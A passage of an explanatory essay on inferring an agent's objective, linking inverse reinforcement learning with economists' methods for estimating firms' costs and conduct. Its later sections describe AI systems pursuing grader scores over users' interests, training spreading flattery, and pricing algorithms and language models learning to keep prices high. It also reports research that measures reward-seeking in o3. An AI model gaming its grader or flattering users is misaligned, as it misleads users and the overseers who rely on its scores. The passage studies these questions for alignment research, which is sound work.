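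One objection is that complexity depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the correct explanation of a person is the single character 0 and every other explanation is very long. Switching between two languages changes complexities by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore limit their result to "reasonable" languages, in which the extra instructions are short. The NeurIPS reviewer, commenting on an earlier draft, objected that being within a constant of the simplest pair means little if the constant is large. The number of possible programs doubles with every extra bit, so allowing 20 extra bits admits about a million times as many programs.

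The conjecture also has a gap, because an explanation can be very long and still be the shortest way to generate the behaviour. If a brain combines a reward with a planner, the shortest program for its behaviour might do the same, and the degenerate pairs would then have to contain that program plus extra instructions. Under a prior that halves an explanation's probability with each extra bit, 20 extra bits would make a degenerate pair about a million times less likely than the sensible one, so simplicity might be enough to reject it. Physicists seem to use similar reasoning when they prefer their laws to a "law" that merely reproduces the history of the universe.

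This reply does not rule out the double negative, in which both the planner and the reward are reversed. If a programming language can express a search for the lowest value as briefly as a search for the highest, the reversed planner is no longer than the original, and a reward of −1 takes about as much space as a reward of 1. Trained AI systems present a further difficulty. The shortest program for such a system's behaviour may be its training code and data, which include a training reward that may differ from the objective the system ends up with.

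Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Penalising slow programs does not exclude the indifferent planner, which runs as fast as the policy. Limiting only the reward's complexity favours the reward that is always zero, and limiting only the planner's complexity favours the greedy planner. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but an observer could still meet that requirement by using the indifferent planner in some states and the greedy planner in the others, in a suitable proportion.

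### Why more environments need not help

When the observer knows the planner, watching the agent in a second environment can identify its reward, as locking the door did in the two rooms. This doesn't work when the planner is unknown, because the planner can respond to the environment as well as to the reward. If someone locks the door, the indifferent planner outputs whatever the agent then does. It fits the agent's behavior in every new environment after the fact but predicts nothing about the next one, which is a good reason to distrust it.

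In the double negative, an agent does as badly as possible by a reversed reward. It behaves in every environment like an agent that does as well as possible by the original reward, so no experiment on its behaviour can separate the two explanations.

A poker example from Armstrong and Mindermann shows how much observers usually take for granted. Alice has a hand that only one possible pair of cards could beat, but Bob has been betting with great confidence. She calls his bet. She may want the money and judge from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and judge from his confidence that he will. Her call is consistent with both rewards, even though they are exact opposites.

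We could learn what Alice wants by watching what she does when she already knows Bob's cards, if we assume that she wants the same thing in both games and uses what she knows sensibly. Armstrong and Mindermann call these "normative assumptions" and argue that observation alone cannot justify them. They suggest that people often agree about one another's motives because they share such assumptions.

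If Alice were a computer program, one could instead read her code to find out whether she estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. This works only if the variable labelled "probability of winning" really represents that probability. Arghal and colleagues similarly looked for information about their grid-walking agent's goal in the model's internal activity, without assuming any form of reward. They could then judge its moves against both the grid and what it appeared to believe about the grid.

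### Learning the planner

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) accepted the impossibility result and tested whether a few assumptions could get around it. They assumed that an agent plans in the same way in similar environments. The double negative still fits the agent's behavior under this assumption, so they also assumed either that the agent is close to optimal or that the observer knows its reward in some tasks.

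They simulated twelve agents on 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried a reward or a penalty. One agent was optimal. Two discounted the future hyperbolically, only one of which foresaw its own changes of mind. Another looked only a few steps ahead. One was overconfident about where its moves would take it, and one was underconfident. The other six were noisy versions of these. A neural network stood in for the unknown planner.

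When some rewards were known, the network learned to plan from 7,000 examples and then inferred the rewards in 1,000 new tasks. When none were known, it first learned to imitate a simulated optimal agent, and training then adjusted the network and the inferred rewards together. The researchers scored each inferred reward by calculating how much true reward an agent would collect if it planned perfectly for the inferred one.

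| Method | Average share of the possible reward |
|---|---|
| Assume the agent is optimal | 67% |
| Assume the agent is Boltzmann-rational | 80% |
| Learn the planner from tasks with known rewards | 90% |
| Learn planner and rewards together, starting from an optimal planner | 86% |
| Learn planner and rewards together, without that start | 3% |

The version that did not start from an optimal planner inferred almost useless rewards but predicted behaviour well. On new grids with the same rewards but different walls, it predicted 72% of the optimal agent's moves, compared with 64% for the version that did start from one. It also predicted better for all five biased agents without noise. So if the planner was free to adjust, accurate predictions in a new environment are weak evidence that the inferred reward is right.

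The researchers were cautious about learning planners because the neural network planned imperfectly. For the optimal agent, an exact planning algorithm scored 98%, while the planner learned from known rewards scored 87%. They concluded that this loss is much larger than the benefit of learning an agent's biases. Their results support this conclusion for agents without noise. But for the noisy version of the optimal agent, the exact algorithm scored only 9%, while the learned planner scored 91%. The exact algorithm averaged 72% over all twelve agents, worse than either successful learning method.

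Both extra assumptions are hard to justify for an AI system. Its developers know the reward it was trained on, but they would need some tasks where they know the objective it actually pursues. Assuming that the system is close to optimal rules out the double negative, but it also leads an observer to interpret the system's mistakes as its preferences.

### When the assumed planner is slightly wrong

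Most IRL methods assume a planner and depend on that assumption being roughly right. Shah and colleagues give the example of a student who expects a paper to take two weeks, starts it a month before the deadline and still misses the deadline after underestimating the work. An observer who instead assumes that the student overvalues the near future might conclude that the student enjoys writing late into the night. An AI assistant that believed this might delete the draft so that the student could write it again.

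Limited attention can cause the same sort of mistake. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) simulates drivers who have to avoid cones and parked cars on a road with patches of ice. A driver concentrating on the cones may fail to notice the ice. Driving over it looks deliberate to an observer who assumes unlimited attention, and when the researchers fitted a reward under that assumption, it included a bonus for driving over ice. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of such methods in transport research, notes more generally that an inferred reward can reflect beliefs and constraints that the model leaves out. For example, if the model omits car ownership, people without cars will seem to dislike motorways.

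A known bias can make an agent's objective easier to identify. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), an agent stands near a hole, with a different reward in each of two directions. A rational agent moves away from the hole regardless of which reward is larger, so its behaviour does not reveal which it prefers. An optimistic agent takes the risk and goes for the larger reward. An observer who knows that the agent is optimistic therefore learns more about its preferences than about a rational agent's.

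Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, study how large an error in the reward a small error about the planner can cause. They measure the error in the reward on a scale from 0 to 1. To compare two rewards, they first remove the parts of each that shaping and redistribution can change without affecting how it ranks policies. They then rescale what is left of each to length 1 and take half the distance between the results. This measure is 0 when the two rewards rank all policies the same way and 1 when they are exact opposites.

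They prove that, under any planner whose policy varies smoothly with the reward, rewards almost 1 apart can produce nearly identical policies. Consider a softmax agent making its last choice, between staying in room 1 and leaving. If it gets 0.01 for staying, it stays 50.25% of the time, and if it gets −0.01, it stays 49.75% of the time. An error of half a percentage point in the assumed frequencies would reverse the inferred preference. The agent is nearly indifferent, but a system built to maximise the inferred reward would always choose the option with the higher reward, whether the difference was 0.01 or 100.

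Any error in the discount factor or the effects of actions, however small, can put the inferred reward about 0.5 from the true one, a distance that corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees between them. The charges and refunds in shaping cancel only at the agent's own discount factor. If the observer uses 0.91 and the true value is 0.9, one hundredth of each refund is left over, and this remainder can be arbitrarily large because the refunds can be.

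By contrast, an observer can misjudge one limit on ability, the uniform noise in a softmax agent's choices, without mistaking the agent's objective. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that this error only rescales the inferred rewards, which still rank every plan correctly.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They too prove that a small error about the planner can be catastrophic, in environments with continuous actions such as steering. But their proof makes the true agent differ from the assumed one at exactly the actions in the data, as if a driver had a peculiar attachment to the precise steering angles that someone happened to record. They consider this unlikely in practice and prove a reassuring result for better-behaved agents:

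expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/*c*) × average divergence between the true and assumed policies

The divergence measures how much the two sets of choice probabilities differ, and *c* measures how sharply the fit worsens as the reward moves away from its best value. If *c* is 0.5 and the average divergence is 0.01, the expected squared error in the reward is at most 0.04, and a better planner model lowers this limit. The result requires, roughly, that raising the reward for chocolate never makes someone switch from chocolate to vanilla. A simple navigation problem violates this condition, but in the researchers' simulations and a test with people playing the game Lunar Lander, small errors in the planner model did not lead to large errors in the reward.

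The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Hong and colleagues assume that only one reward fits the data best, which sets aside the possibility that several rewards fit equally well even when the planner is known. Skalse and Abate object that this assumption is false in most real cases. Their results on discounting and the effects of actions rely on that ambiguity, because they use large hidden rewards that cancel out under the true planner. They acknowledge that restricting the possible rewards might avoid some of their negative results, provided that the true reward satisfies the restriction. An observer with good grounds for such a restriction can be more hopeful that a roughly correct planner is enough to infer the reward.

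### Two ways to match the problems

*Deep PQR* (2020), an IRL paper that uses anchor actions, mentions industrial organisation (the study of firms and markets) as a field where reward functions matter. But nobody seems to have published a comparison between IRL and the identification of firms' conduct, so both matches below are proposals.

| | Formal match | Match in substance |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct | Planner | Objective |
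| Marginal cost | Reward | Ability |

The two problems match in formal structure. A firm's conduct is a rule that turns its costs into a price, as a planner turns a reward into a policy. Assuming Bertrand pricing to infer costs is like assuming a softmax planner to infer rewards. Shah and colleagues learned a planner from tasks with known rewards, much as economists used the sugar refiners' cost records to calculate conduct directly.

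Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem is part of the formal match between the two problems, and it shows that observations narrow down the answer much less in the AI problem. In the earlier market with a price of 6 and a quantity of 4, marginal cost could be anything from 2 to 6, because θ is a single number between 0 and 1. In the AI problem, a planner can be any function from rewards to policies, so the observer can't rule out any reward.

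The match in substance is based on what people want to know. Conduct describes whose profits a firm takes into account, so it corresponds to an AI system's objective, meaning whose interests or which score the system pursues. Marginal cost describes how hard it is to produce one more unit, so it corresponds to the system's ability. In the other match, conduct corresponds to the planner, so switching between the two matches without notice would make an argument invalid.

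In *Watch, Infer, Coordinate* (2026), an observer infers a robot's abilities while holding its objective fixed, much as merger simulation infers firms' costs from assumed conduct. The method compares different possibilities for which actions the robot can carry out by how well each predicts the behaviour of the robot and of a partner who adapts to the robot. The partner's response is useful evidence, just as the prices of rivals outside a merger were in the beer market.

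The closest work on the objective itself comes from Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*. They study agents that care about one another to some degree. In a pair, agent 1 maximises

*r*₁ + λ₁ × *r*₂

where *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the agents' own rewards and λ₁ is the weight agent 1 puts on its partner's. With profits in place of rewards, this is the weight on a rival's profit in merger simulation, except that λ can also be negative, for an agent that wants its partner to do badly. Villin and Dimitrakakis do not discuss firms.

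An observer who sees only one pair of agents can't tell whether an agent does something because it likes the result or because its partner does. A new partner with different habits changes the effects of the agent's actions, much as a new environment would. Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that if the observer knows every weight λ and sees each agent in two groups that differ enough, the agents' own rewards are identified up to a constant. They also report that hiding the weights adds no ambiguity. With one extra agent, three pairs can be enough.

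Their identification results assume that the agents are in a softmax version of equilibrium, that they know one another's rewards, and that each puts the same weight on every partner. The last assumption would fail for a firm that colludes with one rival and competes with another. One of their estimation methods replaces the equilibrium assumption with a weaker one, that some degrees of suboptimality are more likely than others. But the theorem separates two parts of an agent's objective from each other, taking the agent's ability to plan as given.

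### Two agents that behave alike until the task changes

Rotating the demand curve, which distinguished a monopolist from a competitive industry, can in principle also separate an AI system's objective from its abilities. Suppose an AI system writes tests for a piece of software, starting with the most useful. The value of one more test to the user is *a* − *bq*, where *q* is the number already written, *a* is the value of the first test, and *b* is how much the value falls with each test. Adding up these values gives a total benefit of *aq* − *bq*²/2.

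Agent A is helpful but finds each extra test harder to write. It maximises the user's benefit minus an effort cost of 20*q* + *q*²/2. Agent B has a constant effort cost of 20 per test, but it pursues a score. The grader credits every test with the value of the last one, so the score is *q* × (*a* − *bq*), or *aq* − *bq*². Agent B stops early because adding a weaker test would lower the credit for all the others.

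Setting the gain from one more test equal to its effort cost gives

Agent A: *q* = (*a* − 20)/(*b* + 1)

Agent B: *q* = (*a* − 20)/(2*b*)

| Value of the first test, *a* | Rate at which value falls, *b* | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 40 tests | 40 tests |
| 120 | 1 | 50 tests | 50 tests |
| 140 | 1 | 60 tests | 60 tests |
| 140 | 2 | 40 tests | 30 tests |

While *b* is 1, the two formulas are identical, so an observer who varies only *a* cannot tell whether the system stops because it is limited or because it is protecting its score. When *b* rises to 2, Agent B cuts back further, because each extra test lowers the credit for the others by twice as much. The size of the response also measures how mixed an agent's motives are. An agent that gave equal weight to the benefit and the score, and whose effort cost was halfway between Agent A's and Agent B's, would match both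 agents while *b* was 1 and would write about 34 tests in the last case.

The inference requires an exclusion restriction, namely that effort cost does not depend on *b*. Suppose the value of tests falls faster because the new software is simpler and has fewer faults to find. Useful tests would then probably be harder to think of too. If Agent A's effort cost became 20*q* + *q*², it would write 120/4 = 30 tests, and the observer would mistake a helpful agent for one that pursues its score. A safer experiment would keep the software the same and change only how much the user values additional tests. Even then, the restriction could fail if the system noticed the change and put in a different amount of effort.

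The observer also has to know what the agent believes. If Agent A thought that *b* was 3 when it was really 2, it would again write 120/4 = 30 tests. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) treats an agent's model of the world, like its reward, as only partly identifiable from what it does. Asking the agent to estimate the value of a further test might help if it answers honestly.

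An unrestricted planner has no equivalent of the exclusion restriction. In the market, the restriction rules out false accounts of conduct that need the cost function to change with demand. If any planner is allowed, ability can vary with everything, including *b*, so both the 40 tests and the 30 can be attributed to a helpful agent that is less able in the second case. Shah and colleagues assume that an agent plans in the same way in similar environments. This assumption partly replaces the restriction, but it is vaguer because it does not specify which features of the task leave which abilities unchanged.

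Even a valid exclusion restriction would not distinguish an agent that maximises an objective from one that has the opposite objective and minimises it. An agent whose objective was the user's benefit minus effort with the sign reversed, and which always chose the worst option by that objective, would write the same number of tests as Agent A for every *a* and *b*. Economists rule out the equivalent case, a firm that wants to minimise profit but always picks the most profitable option, by assuming that firms try to maximise profit and succeed. That assumption has some support outside the price data, since firms that lose money for long enough usually close.

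## What learning guarantees in place of market equilibrium

Economists infer a firm's costs by assuming that no other price would have earned it more. A seller that is still learning often violates this assumption. If it tries a high price on Monday and a low one on Tuesday, at least one of them is usually a mistake. But many learning algorithms limit the profit lost to such mistakes over a long period, and an observer can use this limit instead of assuming that the market is in equilibrium.

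### Regret

The limit applies to regret, which is how much better an agent would have done with the best fixed action in hindsight:

regret = (average payoff from the best fixed action) − (average payoff received)

The comparison leaves everyone else's actions as they were. If a seller's rival charged 50 all month, the seller's regret is measured against the best single price it could have charged while the rival still charged 50.

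The Hedge algorithm is a standard example. It keeps a weight for each action, raises the weights of actions that would have given high payoffs in the last round, and then picks each action with probability proportional to its weight. Suppose payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and the algorithm learns after each round what payoff every action would have given. With *K* actions and a well-chosen speed of adjustment, its expected average regret after *T* rounds is at most √(ln *K*/(2*T*)). For 10 possible prices and 10,000 rounds, this is about 0.011, or 1% of the payoff range. The bound holds even if the other players keep changing what they do.

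In a Nash equilibrium, where nobody would gain by changing only their own choice, every player's long-run regret is zero. But players can also have low regret without ever settling into an equilibrium. Assuming low regret is therefore weaker than assuming equilibrium, and lets an observer infer less.

### Inferring a bidder's value

*Econometrics for Learning Agents* (Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos, 2015) uses low regret to infer how much a click is worth to advertisers on a search engine. Advertisers bid an amount per click, higher bids generally win better positions, and each advertiser pays the lowest bid that would have kept its position. The observer sees all the bids but not what a click is worth to each advertiser.

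The observer first replays the auctions as if the advertiser had made some fixed bid throughout, while its rivals bid as they really did. This gives the change in the advertiser's clicks, Δ*P*, and in its payment, Δ*C*. A value per click *v* is consistent with a regret of at most ε if, for every fixed bid,

*v* × Δ*P* ≤ Δ*C* + ε

This means the extra clicks from switching to that bid would have been worth at most ε more than they cost. Bids that win more clicks set upper limits on *v*, and bids that win fewer set lower limits.

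Suppose an advertiser can make three bids, and its rivals do the same thing every day.

| Fixed bid | Clicks per day | Payment per day |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 60 | $40 |
| Middle | 100 | $100 |
| High | 120 | $150 |

An advertiser that always makes the middle bid could have bought 20 more clicks for another $50, so if it has no regret, a click is worth at most $2.50 to it. It could also have saved $60 by giving up 40 clicks, so a click is worth at least $1.50. Any value between these limits is equally consistent with its behaviour. If the observer allows a regret of $10 a day, the range widens to between $1.25 and $3.00.

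Now suppose an advertiser makes the low bid on half the days and the high bid on the other half, averaging 90 clicks for $95 a day. No value per click gives it zero regret. Its regret is smallest if a click is worth $1.50. At that value it earned $40 a day and the middle bid would have earned $50, so its regret is $10 a day.

Nekipelov and colleagues choose a single estimate by minimising regret as a share of the best possible payoff. At $1.50, regret is 20% of that payoff. At $2.50, regret is $20 a day and the best payoff is $150, so the share is 13%. Using relative rather than absolute regret therefore moves the estimate from one end of the earlier range to the other.

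Both estimates could also be wrong because the method assumes the value of a click stays the same. If a click is worth $1 to the advertiser on half the days and $3 on the rest, the low bid is best on the $1 days and the high bid on the $3 days. An advertiser that bids accordingly never makes a mistake, but the observer would conclude that it has regret of at least $10 a day.

Nekipelov and colleagues applied the method to a week of data from nine Bing advertising accounts that changed their bids often, and so probably used algorithms. For a typical account, bids averaged about 60% of the inferred value of a click. Almost 30% of an account's listings (individual ads with their own bids) had close to zero regret. For the others, the smallest relative regret that could explain the data was spread fairly evenly between 0 and 40%. Nekipelov and colleagues suggest that the advertisers were still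 learning how to bid on these listings, though changing values could produce the same pattern. They couldn't check their estimates because they had no record of the advertisers' true values.

### Giving more weight to values with less regret

*A "Quantal Regret" Method for Structural Econometrics in Repeated Games* (Nisan and Noti, 2018) tested such methods on experiments where the true values were known. In one game, a player chose Up or Down 200 times while an opponent chose Left or Right. Down gave the player 9 against Left and 10 against Right. Up gave 0 against Right and *x* against Left, and the observer had to infer *x*. The opponent chose Left in 68% of rounds, and the player chose Up in only 11%.

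If the two were in equilibrium, the player would be indifferent between Up and Down, which makes *x* about 13.7. Among whole numbers, regret is smallest at 13, where it is 0.12 per round. Regret rises much faster above 13 than below it. It is 1.47 at 16, because the player would have missed a lot of payoff by rarely choosing Up, but only 0.33 at 10. A person who makes occasional mistakes is therefore more likely to have faced an *x* of 10 than of 16.

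The quantal regret method takes this into account by averaging over all possible values:

estimate = [sum of *x* × exp(−λ × regret(*x*))] / [sum of exp(−λ × regret(*x*))]

where λ sets how quickly a value loses weight as its regret rises. With λ = 3 the estimate is 10.2, and the true value was 10. The step from minimising regret to this average resembles the step from an optimal planner to a Boltzmann-rational one.

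Nisan and Noti compared the methods on 108 sessions of twelve such games and on auctions in which 120 people bid for advertising positions. The auctions used either the generalised second-price rule described above or the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) rule, under which each bidder pays for the loss they impose on the others. The table gives the root mean square error, a measure of typical error that counts large errors more heavily.

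| Experiment | Equilibrium | Smallest regret | Quantal regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-player games | 3.41 | 3.25 | 2.29 |
| Auctions, VCG | 6.46 | 6.26 | 4.22 |
| Auctions, second price | 9.73 or 9.87, depending on the equilibrium | 8.02 | 5.09 |

Replacing equilibrium with minimal regret helped only a little in the first two rows. Most of the improvement came from allowing for mistakes. *From Behavioral Theories to Econometrics* (Noti, 2021) later compared quantal regret with four models of equilibrium among people who make mistakes or rely on small samples of experience. The equilibrium models came close to the true value more often but made more large errors, so quantal regret had the lower mean squared error. All the players in these experiments were people, and software may make different mistakes.

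### Learning sellers, and why the answer is usually a set

Lomys and Magnolfi (2024), in *Estimation of Games under No Regret*, extended the approach from auctions to markets where software sets prices. They assume that each seller's regret goes to zero in the long run at every cost level it faces. Sellers need not know who their competitors are, and the software need not calculate its regret.

Lomys and Magnolfi prove that sellers satisfy this assumption exactly when the long-run frequencies of prices and costs approach a set of patterns called Bayes coarse correlated equilibria. In such a pattern, no seller with a given cost would gain by switching permanently to one fixed price while the others carried on as before. The frequencies may keep moving within the set forever, so the observer cannot assume the data come from one particular equilibrium. To estimate costs, Lomys and Magnolfi keep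 every cost distribution under which at least one of these equilibria could have produced the observed prices. Because the software may still be learning, they also allow for some error, and they set its size using known results on how fast such algorithms learn.

Lomys and Magnolfi apply their method to Swappa, an online marketplace for used smartphones. For the largest sellers, they estimated marginal costs $56 to $90 below the prices on centralised platforms, and average markups of $21 to $51 per phone. These markups were well below those of Gazelle, a company that buys used phones and resells them. The large sellers were the most likely to use pricing software, but Lomys and Magnolfi had to assume that these sellers' prices had low regret.

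Even when a market settles down, a small allowance for regret can leave a wide range of costs. In the earlier two-firm market, each firm charged 60 and sold 40 units, and a firm that raised its price by 1 lost two sales. While its rival charges 60, a firm with marginal cost *c* has a regret of

(40 − *c*)²/2

The regret is zero if *c* is 40, the cost implied by Bertrand pricing. If the observer allows a regret of 8, which is 1% of the firm's profit at that cost, *c* could be anything from 36 to 44, and the markup anything from 16 to 24. A firm loses almost nothing by setting a price slightly above or below the best one, so its behaviour gives only a rough indication of its costs.

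More data reduces only part of this uncertainty. Nekipelov and colleagues show that, under their weakest smoothness assumption, an observer can learn the limits of the set from *N* auctions almost as fast as earlier methods could estimate a single value by assuming equilibrium. The error shrinks more slowly by a factor of only (log *N*)^(1/3), or about 2.4 for a million auctions. But learning the limits more precisely does not narrow the set. That would require the bidder's regret to fall, or the observer to see the bidder in auctions with different prices.

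Assuming low regret also means assuming something about conduct. If the two firms price jointly and their true cost is 20, each has a regret of 200, because it could have earned 1,800 by charging 50 and earned only 1,600. An observer who assumes low regret will infer a cost of 40 and a markup half its true size. Lomys and Magnolfi therefore recommend their method mainly for decentralised markets, where collusion between algorithms is less of a concern than in markets with a few large sellers. Most of Swappa probably fits this description, but the low markups they found there partly reflect the assumption that sellers were not colluding. Where costs are known, persistent regret can instead be used as a sign of collusion, as in research by Hartline, Long and Zhang that Lomys and Magnolfi cite.

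### Pricing algorithms with a known reward

Simulated pricing algorithms are a useful test because the programmer chooses the reward. Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello (2020) ran the best-known experiments with Q-learning, an early form of reinforcement learning. A Q-learning seller keeps a table with an estimated long-run value for every price in every situation, such as each combination of last period's prices. After each period it moves the relevant estimate towards

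profit + β × (highest estimate in the new situation)

where β is the discount factor. It usually picks the price with the highest estimate but sometimes tries another at random. Each seller's reward was its own profit, and the sellers could not communicate. They nevertheless learned to charge more than the competitive price. When the researchers forced one seller to cut its price, its rival cut its own price too, and both then gradually returned to the higher level.

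The two-firm market shows how a seller that cares only about its own profit can end up doing this. Suppose cost is 20, both sellers charge 60, and a price cut by either would make both charge the Bertrand price of 46.7 in every later period. A seller that cuts its price to 50 gains 200 once, then earns about 1,422 instead of 1,600 in each later period, a loss of 178. With β at 0.9, those future losses are worth 1,600 today, which is more than the gain of 200, so the price cut is unprofitable.

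An economist who knows the cost could still estimate how much weight, *w*, each seller puts on its rival's profit. Raising the price from 60 by 1 earns the seller 40 on its existing sales and loses it two sales worth 40 each, one of which goes to the rival. The pricing condition is therefore

40 − 80 + 40*w* = 0

and *w* is 1. The estimate implies that each seller values its rival's profit as much as its own, although the programmed reward gives that profit no weight at all. Fan and Sullivan's objection to such weights applies here, because fear of a price war can support the same price. If we match conduct to an AI system's objective, we would get this seller's objective wrong, even with its costs and demand known exactly.

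The mistake matters when conditions change. If the programmer lowered β to 0.5, the future losses would be worth only 178, less than the 200 a seller gains by cutting its price, so the threat could no longer hold the price at 60. But sellers that really valued each other's profit as much as their own would keep charging 60, because that price maximises their combined profit in every period.

An observer could also force one seller to charge 50 for a while, then return its price to 60. If the other seller valued its rival's profit as much as its own, it would respond to the cut by charging 55 and go back to 60 as soon as its rival did. If it were following the threat, it would charge 46.7 and stay there after its rival had returned to 60. In the simulations the punishment was temporary, but it still outlasted the price cut. Prices may also be high because an algorithm has rarely tried lower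 ones and has not learned that they are more profitable. Such an algorithm might not react to its rival's cut at all.

Newer experiments replace Q-learning with language models. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) instructed language models to pursue long-run profit and had them set prices in simulated markets. Prices quickly rose above the competitive level without any instruction to collude, and seemingly harmless changes in the wording of the instructions substantially affected how far they rose. Concern about price wars seemed to be part of the reason for the higher prices. The objective is less certain here than in the Q-learning experiments. A Q-learning seller's table contains estimates of the programmed reward, but a language model has tendencies from its earlier training and may only partly follow its instructions.

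### The training reward and the learned objective

Developers also know the reward they use to train a language model by reinforcement learning, but low regret on that reward does not by itself show that the model is pursuing it.

One difficulty is that such training comes with no general guarantee of low regret. The idealised version of many learning rules is an equation that biologists use for natural selection, the replicator equation:

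growth in a behaviour's share = its share × (its payoff − average payoff)

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) explains that some standard learning rules follow this equation when each update is very small. Training has converged when no behaviour's share is growing. But a behaviour with a share of zero cannot grow, however high its reward would be, so training can stop at a poor result if the model never tries a better approach.

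Even if training does produce low regret, this only describes what the model does and how much reward it gets, and many internal processes could be responsible. *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) discusses training in terms of "cognitive patterns", computations inside an AI system that influence its actions. One example is a pattern that makes a robot grab any rubbish near the centre of its view. This pattern could give a robot rewarded for collecting rubbish very low regret without representing the reward at all. If we applied a regret-based method to the robot's behaviour, the training reward would fit well simply because training had shaped the behaviour to earn it.

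In the software-testing example, the helpful Agent A and the score-pursuing Agent B write the same number of tests when *b*, the rate at which the value of tests falls, is 1. If every training task has a *b* of 1, the two agents get the same reward on every task, whatever the developer rewards. Training therefore favours neither, and which one the developer gets depends on the model's starting point and how easily it learns each pattern. The agents behave differently only when *b* changes, and low regret on the training tasks doesn't show how the model will behave then.

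If demand rotates, a pricing algorithm that keeps learning may set a bad price for a time, but its average regret will fall again as it collects new data. By contrast, developers usually stop updating a language model's parameters before they release it. The model can still adapt to what it reads during a task, but no theorem guarantees that this will lead to low regret on the training reward. Economists can simulate a merger because they assume that firms will choose new prices by the same objective afterward. A language model that learned habits in training may instead continue them in a new situation where they no longer earn the reward.

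### Which traits training spreads

If the training reward does not determine what a model learns, it helps to know what else training makes more common. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, use another result from evolutionary biology, the Price equation. For a trait that anyone can score from a prompt and the model's answer, it gives

change in the average trait = covariance of ω and the trait

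where ω is the probability of an answer after a training update divided by its probability before. A trait becomes more common if the answers that show it are the ones that become more likely, even if the reward ignores the trait.

For example, suppose 60% of a model's answers are correct, and two thirds of the correct answers flatter the user but only a quarter of the wrong ones do. Half of its answers are therefore flattering. Training rewards only correctness and raises the share of correct answers to 80%. If the proportions of correct and wrong answers that flatter the user stay the same, the overall share of flattering answers rises to about 58% (80% × 2/3 + 20% × 1/4 ≈ 58%). An observer who saw only this increase might conclude that the developer had rewarded flattery.

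Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a small language model that solved multiple-choice arithmetic problems. Each prompt included a suggested answer, which was correct between 10% and 90% of the time depending on the version of the experiment, and the reward depended only on giving the correct answer. They measured how far a wrong suggestion pulled the model towards it, and the equation closely tracked how this pull changed during training. A close fit is expected, because the equation is an identity and must hold exactly if all the probabilities are known. The experiment shows that a sample of answers is enough to estimate it. Because ω is calculated using the model as it is after each update, the equation accounts for a change that has already happened and doesn't forecast the next one.

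An objective is harder to score than flattery because when Agents A and B produce identical work, any score based on that work is the same for both. Soubki and colleagues also applied the equation to features of a model's internal activity. These features could in principle distinguish the two agents, but only if researchers knew which feature corresponded to which objective.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, deals more directly with what causes such changes. Their framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, quantitatively describes the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. They aim to identify the pressures that spread misaligned traits, so that developers can act on the cause. They tested the framework on several models and training methods.

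One trait that training might spread is reward-seeking, meaning doing what the agent believes its grader will score highly. *Physics of RL* hypothesizes that more varied training makes this trait more likely to emerge. Some invented numbers show why variety could matter. Suppose a model gets 100 updates, and each update multiplies by 1.1 the strength of every pattern that would have earned reward on that task. If all the tasks come from one environment, a habit that works only there and a general strategy of working out what the grader will score highly both grow by the same factor. If the tasks are spread evenly over ten environments, each local habit gets only ten updates and becomes 2.6 times as strong, while the general strategy gets all 100 and becomes about 13,800 times as strong. Even if the general strategy started with a thousandth of each habit's strength, it would end up about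 five times as strong as each habit. In the more careful toy model in *Physics of RL*, enough variety likewise lets reward-seeking dominate even when it is very unlikely at the start.

The same argument applies to benign strategies. Working out what the user wants is also useful in every environment, and if graders reward good work, training strengthens it as fast as working out what the grader wants. It falls behind only on tasks where the grader rewards something the user would not want. When the two earn the same reward, whichever starts stronger is likely to stay ahead. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* describes "rich-get-richer" dynamics, in which the model's state before reinforcement learning affects what the training amplifies. Such differences might help explain why Apollo Research and OpenAI found growing reward-seeking in successive versions of OpenAI's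 o3, while vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, did not find the effect in the open model Olmo 3.

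## Experiments that test what a language model is pursuing

A language model that pursues helpfulness and one that pursues a high score will act alike as long as the grader, the automated process that scores answers, rewards helpful work. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tried to tell them apart by changing what a model believes its grader rewards. They found that successive versions of OpenAI's o3 became more reward-seeking.

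### Two copies with opposite beliefs

The researchers trained the model further on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers, that treat the claim about the grader's preference as fact. They did this rather than state the preference in a prompt because the claims were false and often implausible, so a capable model might reject them or treat the prompt as a test. The documents describe what the grader rewards but never show an AI system acting on it, because the model might then copy the behaviour without aiming to satisfy the grader.

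Changing one belief doesn't reveal much. Suppose that, according to the documents, the grader prefers list comprehensions (a compact way to build lists in the Python programming language) to ordinary loops. If the model starts writing comprehensions, it may be pursuing the score, or it may have inferred that users like comprehensions too. Højmark and colleagues call the second possibility belief transfer, and it spoiled their early trials. For example, they had trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents in which EU law required comprehensions. The model reasoned that the leadership must endorse EU law, and wrote comprehensions.

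They therefore set two authorities against each other. One copy of the model learns that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops, and a second copy learns the reverse. The measure is

grader gap = (rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers them and users prefer loops) − (rate when users prefer them and the grader prefers loops)

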